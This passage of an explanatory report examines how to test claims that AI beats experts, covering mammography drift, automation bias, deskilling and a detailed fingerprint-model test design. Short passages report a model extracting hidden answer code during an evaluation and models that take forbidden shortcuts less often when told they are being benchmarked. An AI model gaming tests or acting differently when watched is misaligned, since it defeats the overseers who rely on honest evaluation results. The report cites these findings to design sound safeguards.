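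Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers were clinically important. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively. In the Aberdeen study, 4 of the 11 cancers added by AI were in situ, compared with 23 of the 106 found by routine screening, but these numbers are too small to show a difference.

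The next screening rounds could help settle the question. If AI support only finds cancers sooner, the control group should catch up, while an excess of cancers in the AI group that lasts for many years would point to overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial's published analyses measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Pathologists also disagree with each other, so whether a flag on a borderline lesion counts as a hit or a false alarm can depend on which pathologist reads it. The six dermatopathologists agreed on only 43 of 73 skin samples, which shows how common disagreement can be in hard cases. If a model flags many borderline lesions, its measured accuracy could rise or fall by several points with a different pathologist.

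Verification bias and overdiagnosis tend to distort a model's measured accuracy in opposite directions. When researchers run a model on old mammograms, nobody acts on its flags, so slow-growing cancers that only the model spotted count as false positives. In a trial, doctors biopsy the women it flags, and such cancers count as correct detections.

### Drift after deployment

A model's accuracy can change after a study ends because the scanners, patients and surrounding software change. Researchers call this *drift*. Kelly and colleagues saw it when they connected their system to the live mammogram feed of two London screening services for about two months. Nobody used its answers to treat patients. They had chosen the system's thresholds using mammograms from around 2016, while the live ones dated from late 2023 and early 2024.

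| Recall rate | AI, first weeks | First reader, first weeks | AI, after reset | First reader, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI still sorted mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 both times, but its recall threshold was too low. New equipment was probably one cause of the problem. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on the previous one. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, but at the second service the AI's recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's.

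The deployment team adjusted the AI using recall rates because they had no better measure. Cancers are too rare to track week by week, and screening found only 73 in the whole deployment. A drop in sensitivity would show up mainly as interval cancers, years later. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues kept the scanners' hardware and software unchanged during the study to avoid the problem. Even so, their AI recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had advised recalibrating it, but there was no time.

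Follow-up evidence becomes outdated as AI programs change. The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in December 2022 and reported its interval cancers in January 2026, and a vendor can release several versions of a program in that time. An updated version may be better, but the trial didn't test it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

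### Experts who work with AI

The human experts' performance can change as well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, including when it flags nothing. Hall reports on a study led by Adnan Taib in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, some with AI support. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, radiologists found 39% with AI support and 71% without it. When using AI, their eyes also rested on fewer points per second. The study had only 14 such cases and deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. If an AI misses 10 cancers in 100, a 32-point drop in detection on those 10 would mean about three more missed cancers, but the AI's help with the other 90 might make up for that.

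AI can also make readers more reluctant to flag a mammogram as suspicious. In the reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where half of the 758 women had cancer, pairs of radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms, increasing their specificity from 67% to 86%. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the many mammograms it left unflagged probably made radiologists who expected many cancers more hesitant to flag them.

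Human readers may also perform better when they are in a study. During the Aberdeen study, routine double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in the earlier study there. De Vries and colleagues suggest that readers may have changed their habits because they knew about the study, though pandemic delays and ordinary variation could also explain the increase.

Doctors may lose skill after long use of AI. Sánchez cites a Polish study of colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics adopted AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795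 to 1,382, and that the workload may have been the cause.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
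|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian result is therefore weak evidence against deskilling, and the two studies conflict less clearly than their conclusions suggest.

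If deskilling happens, the expert baseline will depend on when researchers measure it. Radiologists who have used AI every day for five years may do worse without it than they once did, and a model tested against them would look better without having improved. Researchers can avoid this by measuring experts before their hospital adopts AI, but only while there are still hospitals that have not adopted it.

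## A test design that could support the claim

Suppose a company says its model beats fingerprint examiners at deciding whether two prints came from the same finger. This is one of the easier claims to test, because volunteers can leave prints whose source is on record and two large studies have already measured how often examiners err. But a convincing test might have to be bigger than any forensic scientists have run, because examiners rarely make false matches and a few of them make most of those errors.

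### Turning the slogan into a claim

A testable version of the claim would be that, on pairs of prints like those US crime laboratories compare after a database search, version 3 of the model makes fewer false matches and misses fewer true matches than the average working examiner, and reaches a conclusion at least as often.

Under this wording, the developer can't swap in a new version halfway through, and a model can't win by declaring a match only when the prints are perfect. The comparison is with one examiner working alone, so a win wouldn't show that the model beats the best examiners or a laboratory where a second person checks the first examiner's work.

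A comparison of two readers has to count missed matches as well as false ones, because a model that never declares a match makes no false matches. Courts care most about false matches. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022), which describes how the FBI and the Ames Laboratory prepared their firearms study, quotes a ruling that called the rate of missed matches "immaterial" when a prosecutor offers a match as evidence. That may be right for a judge deciding whether to admit the match.

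### Making the items

Volunteers handle the kinds of objects that police collect, and the testers record who touched what. The 2022 fingerprint study used 150 latent prints from 23 people. A test with thousands of pairs would need far more prints and people, because comparisons that reuse the same print are not independent trials.

To match the difficulty of casework, the testers can take a random sample of prints from laboratories' files and score their clarity with software. They can then choose volunteers' prints with the same spread of scores, which doesn't require knowing who left the prints in the files. To and Cuellar mention two suitable programs, LQMetric for latent prints and NFIQ 2 for clean ones. Clarity doesn't fully determine difficulty, though. In Houston's blind tests, according to CSAFE, the right person was among the top ten search results 41.7% of the time, compared with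 the 53.4% expected from the prints' quality. It would therefore be sensible to show a mixture of case prints and volunteers' prints to a few examiners who won't take the test, and to check that they abstain about equally often on both.

Many of the different-source pairs should be *close non-matches*, which *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* defines as two impressions that are hard to tell apart because they share similar features. The testers can find some by removing a volunteer's own record from a large database, searching it for the volunteer's latent print and keeping the best candidates. They should use several search programs, so that the look-alikes don't all depend on how one program measures similarity. They also have to check that no candidate is the volunteer enrolled under another name. Comparing the other nine fingers should reveal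 this.

If the test has a larger share of hard pairs than casework does, the testers can correct for this afterwards by weighting the errors. Suppose 10% of case prints are poor but 40% of the test prints are. Each error on a poor print then counts as a quarter of an error, and each error on any other print counts as one and a half. The testers should still publish separate results for each grade of print, since the Bullet Black Box Working Group warns that an overall rate mostly reflects the mix of items in the test.

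### Choosing the examiners

Cuellar and colleagues recommend first describing the whole population of examiners, including their training and their laboratories' rules, and then drawing a random or systematic sample. For fingerprints, the testers could list the laboratories, select some, giving each a chance proportional to its number of examiners, and then sample examiners from each one selected.

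Drawing experts at random helps less as more of them decline. If half of those chosen decline, the study again relies partly on volunteers. Laboratory directors would have to make the test part of the working week, and the testers would have to report how many people refused and how they differed from those who took part.

### The same images and the same choices

The examiner and the model should see the same two images at the same resolution, without background information about the case. Neither should see the candidate's search rank or score, because both can influence an examiner's judgment, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process*. Examiners should have their usual software and enough time, and the testers should record both.

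Researchers seldom report the conditions under which they tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people do on visual question tests, includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human score or other human baseline. One of the 49 stated a time limit, and a different one stated the screen resolution.

The AI and the examiners need to choose from the same answers: identification, exclusion, inconclusive, and "no value" for a print too poor to compare. Both should also rate their confidence, so that the testers can compare error rates when each gives a conclusive answer on the same share of prints. According to *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, information about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases is limited, which is a reason not to rely on the categories alone.

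The testers must fix the scoring rule before anyone answers, because several rules are defensible. The Bullet Black Box Working Group lists three denominators for an error rate: every pair shown, every pair judged good enough to compare, and every pair that received a conclusion. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, the report of the 2022 fingerprint study, the examiners' rate of missed matches is 4.2%, 5.0% or 6.3%, depending on the denominator. A developer who could choose the denominator afterwards could make the examiners' error rate look about two points higher.

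The written plan should also specify the statistical test, the model's confidence threshold, how blank answers will be handled and the stopping rule. Monson, Smith and Bajic advise running a pilot first, to find practical problems before the plan is final and avoid changing it after seeing results.

### Keeping the answers away from the model

An outside body with no stake in the result should hold the answers. With ordinary software, this mainly keeps the answers from the developer, but some recent models search for the answers themselves. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer.

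An outside body should run a frozen copy of the model on its own machines, with no internet connection and no data except the test images. It should keep the answer key on a separate system. Before the test starts, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the test plan and answer key, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed either file.

### How many items

When an examiner and the model judge the same pairs, only the *discordant* pairs, which exactly one of them gets wrong, provide evidence about which is more accurate. *McNemar's test* checks whether the errors on these pairs split evenly between the two, as they would on average if the examiner and the model were equally accurate.

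Say that only the examiner errs on 1.5% of items and only the model errs on 0.5%. Then 2% of items are discordant, and the error is the examiner's on three-quarters of them. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, the number of discordant items needed is

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 29

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the denominator measures how far the expected split is from an even one. Since only 2% of items are discordant, the test needs 29 / 0.02 = 1,450 items to yield 29 discordant ones.

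The version of the test matters with numbers this small. If 29 items are discordant, the exact version requires the examiner to be wrong on at least 21 of them, which happens 71% of the time under these assumptions. The slightly less strict mid-*p* version requires at least 20, which happens 83% of the time. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* also found the exact version considerably less powerful than the alternatives.

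The 2% discordance rate is a guess, and the sample size depends heavily on it. If the examiner errs on 2% of all items and the model on 1%, that discordance rate means they share a quarter of the examiner's mistakes. If their errors were independent, nearly 3% of items would be discordant, those items would split more evenly, and the test would need about 2,250 items to detect the same one-point gap.

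A small pilot won't settle how many cases a test needs. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of AI diagnoses in an emergency intensive care unit, used 30 pilot cases to plan its sample. It assumed a gap of 18 percentage points between two models, which required at least 156 cases. But in the pilot, one model alone was right in seven cases and the other alone in four, a gap of 10 points. Detecting a gap that size would take about 440 cases.

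One remedy is to count the discordant items partway through the real test. If both sides must choose between "same" and "different", every disagreement is a discordant item, so an analyst can count them without seeing the answer key or learning who is ahead. The outside body can then add items if too few are discordant.

The calculation so far combines both kinds of error. Our claim treats them separately, and false matches are much rarer than the other kind. In the table, the examiners' rates are close to those in the 2022 study, and the model's rates are invented.

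| What the test should show | Only the examiner errs | Only the model errs | Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors of any kind | 1.5% | 0.5% | 29 | 1,450 |
| Fewer missed matches | 4% | 2% | 69 | 1,150 same-source pairs |
| Fewer false matches | 0.2% | 0.05% | 20 | 8,000 different-source pairs |

A test with an 80% chance of showing each of the last two results has only about a 64% chance of showing both. To raise that to 80%, the testers would need about 1,500 same-source and 9,700 different-source pairs.

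#### An absolute limit instead of a comparison

The company might prefer to show that the model's false positive rate is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 different-source pairs with no errors. If the model makes one error, it takes about 4,750 pairs.

A good model could easily fail. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 pairs without a mistake. Even at 0.02%, its chance would be 55%. With 6,300 pairs, the testers could allow two errors, and a model with a true error rate of 0.02% would then pass 87% of the time. The company has to set the number of pairs and permitted errors in advance, and can't keep adding pairs until the result looks good.

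#### Several examiners, repeated items

Showing the same pair to many examiners adds no evidence about the model. In the 2022 study, an average of 47 examiners judged each of the 300 pairs, giving 14,224 responses, but a model would give only 300. Only 151 of the pairs came from different people, so a model that made no errors on them could still have a false positive rate of up to 2%, about ten times the examiners' rate. Rerunning that study with an AI as an extra participant therefore can't show that the AI makes fewer false matches than the examiners.

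The test needs thousands of distinct pairs, most of them judged by one or two examiners. Perhaps a tenth of them should go to many examiners, so that the testers can tell whether errors come from hard pairs or weak examiners.

Answers from the same examiner aren't independent either. If each examiner judges *m* pairs and the correlation between one person's errors is ρ, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of roughly

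1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the 2022 study, one of the 156 participants made most of the false matches, which by a rough calculation puts ρ at about 0.05. If each examiner judges 80 different-source pairs, the number of answers needed then rises by a factor of nearly 5, from 8,000 to almost 40,000, which requires about 500 examiners. Giving each examiner more pairs hardly reduces the number of examiners, which never falls below about 400.

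This is an approximation, and it depends largely on one error-prone participant. Cuellar and colleagues recommend the FDA's iMRMC software for calculating the sample size, and note that rates close to zero may need exact methods. With 150 examiners, the company could show that its model makes fewer false matches than *those* examiners, but the result might depend on whether the sample included anyone as error-prone as that participant. The claim about missed matches is easier to support because those errors are more common.

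### Hiding the test from both sides

A test of this size can't be hidden in casework, since the Houston laboratory collected only a few hundred blind fingerprint results over several years. But a smaller hidden test could measure how much examiners' behavior changes when they know they are being tested. Suppose they call 18% of pairs inconclusive in the declared test and 13% in ordinary work. Detecting that difference would take about 820 disguised pairs and as many declared ones, which several laboratories could manage together. If the two rates differ, the testers should compare the model with the examiners at the examiners' coverage in ordinary work.

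The first danger in testing a model is that it has already seen the items. The safest precaution is to collect the prints after training has finished and never put them online. The testers can also mix in older, published pairs of the same quality. If the model does much better on the published pairs than on the new ones, it has probably memorized them. Each set of items can be used for only one test per developer, because the images might end up in the next version's training data.

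A general-purpose model might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, which a program built only to turn two images into a score probably can't do. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. The same month, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that it was a benchmark. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than perceptual judgment, but it suggests that a model's behavior in a declared test can differ from what users get.

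The outside body should send test pairs to the model the way a laboratory would send real ones, with the same instructions and file names, and scatter them among real cases. Anthropic found that more realistic scenarios made models less likely to show awareness of a test. The body can also add a line to a random half of the pairs saying that this is a test. If the answers differ, it should report the results from the pairs without the line. No difference would be reassuring, but the model might have recognized the test in both halves.

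### What the testers should report

Several standards already cover most of this. STARD-AI extends a checklist that medical journals use for diagnostic accuracy studies to cover AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) was written for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, but its section on human baselines would suit fingerprint tests equally well. Developers who follow it report the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers who report no human baseline have to explain why.

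*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a review in which Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for human baselines, applied it to a large sample of published ones, and found systematic shortcomings in how researchers had built the comparison.

Cuellar and colleagues quote 2007 guidance in which the FDA says that a study of a diagnostic test should be large enough for the desired level of uncertainty and include patients across the entire range of disease. The FDA also warns that accuracy estimates can be biased if the sample doesn't represent the people on whom doctors will use the test. Similarly, a fingerprint study should include the full range of prints, from clear to barely usable. The FDA wrote this guidance for medical products, so a company selling a fingerprint model isn't obliged to follow it.

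### When nobody knows the answer

Fingerprints are unusual because volunteers can provide prints whose source is known. Volunteers can't provide tumours in the same way, and there is usually no record of who left a real crime-scene print. Without a known correct answer, a test can use one of four substitutes, each of which supports a weaker claim.

Later evidence resolves some old cases, for example when DNA from the same object identifies a person. A model may have made fewer errors than the examiners on those cases. However, these cases are not a random sample, and the examiner's decision often determined whether anyone kept investigating.

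**Planted items.** Testers can mix items with known answers in with the unknown ones, such as a volunteer's fingerprint among prints from real cases, or a scan with a digitally inserted lesion among ordinary scans. They score only the planted items. If a model makes fewer errors than experts on these, the result is weak evidence when planted items look different from real ones. To check for this, testers can train a separate program to pick out the planted items. If it does much better than chance, the model may be reacting to the same differences.

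In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors that can be detected without an answer key. If several inputs are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related too. When the model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, although nobody can say which.

They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Turning or mirroring the board makes no difference in a position without pawns or castling, so the program's evaluation shouldn't change. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a sample of 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, about 180 positions. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting the program examine eight times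 as many positions before answering cut the failures only three- to sevenfold.

Similar rules apply to fingerprints. The answer shouldn't change if the testers swap the two prints or rotate both by the same angle. A more useful rule is that one latent print can't come from two people, because it lets testers detect errors without knowing who left the prints. Suppose a laboratory takes 1,000 unsolved case prints and has the model compare each with prints from ten different people. If the model matches 12 of the case prints to two people each, at least 12 of its matches are false, and its false positive rate on these comparisons is at least 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

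Passing these consistency checks proves very little, however. A model that answers "exclusion" to everything passes them all, and so does one that makes the same mistake every time. The checks put only a lower bound on a reader's error rate, so they can refute a claim of near-perfection. Showing that the model beats the examiners requires an upper bound on the model's error rate, which the checks can't provide.

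**Agreement bounds.** The method of Xu, Walder and Xu does provide a ceiling, using the rates at which experts agree with one another and with the model. It can support the claim that the model is more accurate than the average expert, but only if the model hasn't learned the experts' shared mistakes, which is in doubt when it was trained on their labels.

### What each kind of evidence allows someone to say

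Each sentence in the table assumes that the model won and that the difference was statistically significant.

| Evidence | Sentence it licenses |
|---|---|
| Agreement with expert labels | "The model gives the same answer as these experts on 95% of items." |
| Agreement bounds | "The model is more accurate than the average of these experts, provided it doesn't share their mistakes." |
| Consistency checks, failed | "The model is wrong on at least this share of items." |
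| Consistency checks, passed | "We looked for these contradictions and found none." |
| Declared proficiency test | "The model meets the minimum standard that laboratories set for examiners." |
| Planted items | "The model made fewer errors than the experts on the items we planted." |
| Past cases with later outcomes | "Among cases whose outcome became known, the model made fewer errors than the original readers." |
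| Known-origin items, volunteer examiners | "On these items, the model made fewer errors than these examiners, who knew it was a test." |
| 3,000 different-source pairs, no errors | "On pairs like these, the model's false positive rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence." |
| Known-origin items matched to casework, several hundred randomly drawn examiners | "On pairs like those in casework, this version of the model makes fewer errors than the average examiner does in a declared test." |
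| The same, plus disguised items for both sides | "On pairs like those in casework, this version of the model makes fewer errors than the average examiner does in ordinary work." |
| Randomized trial of experts with the model's help | "Experts who used the model in this way did better than experts who worked without it." |
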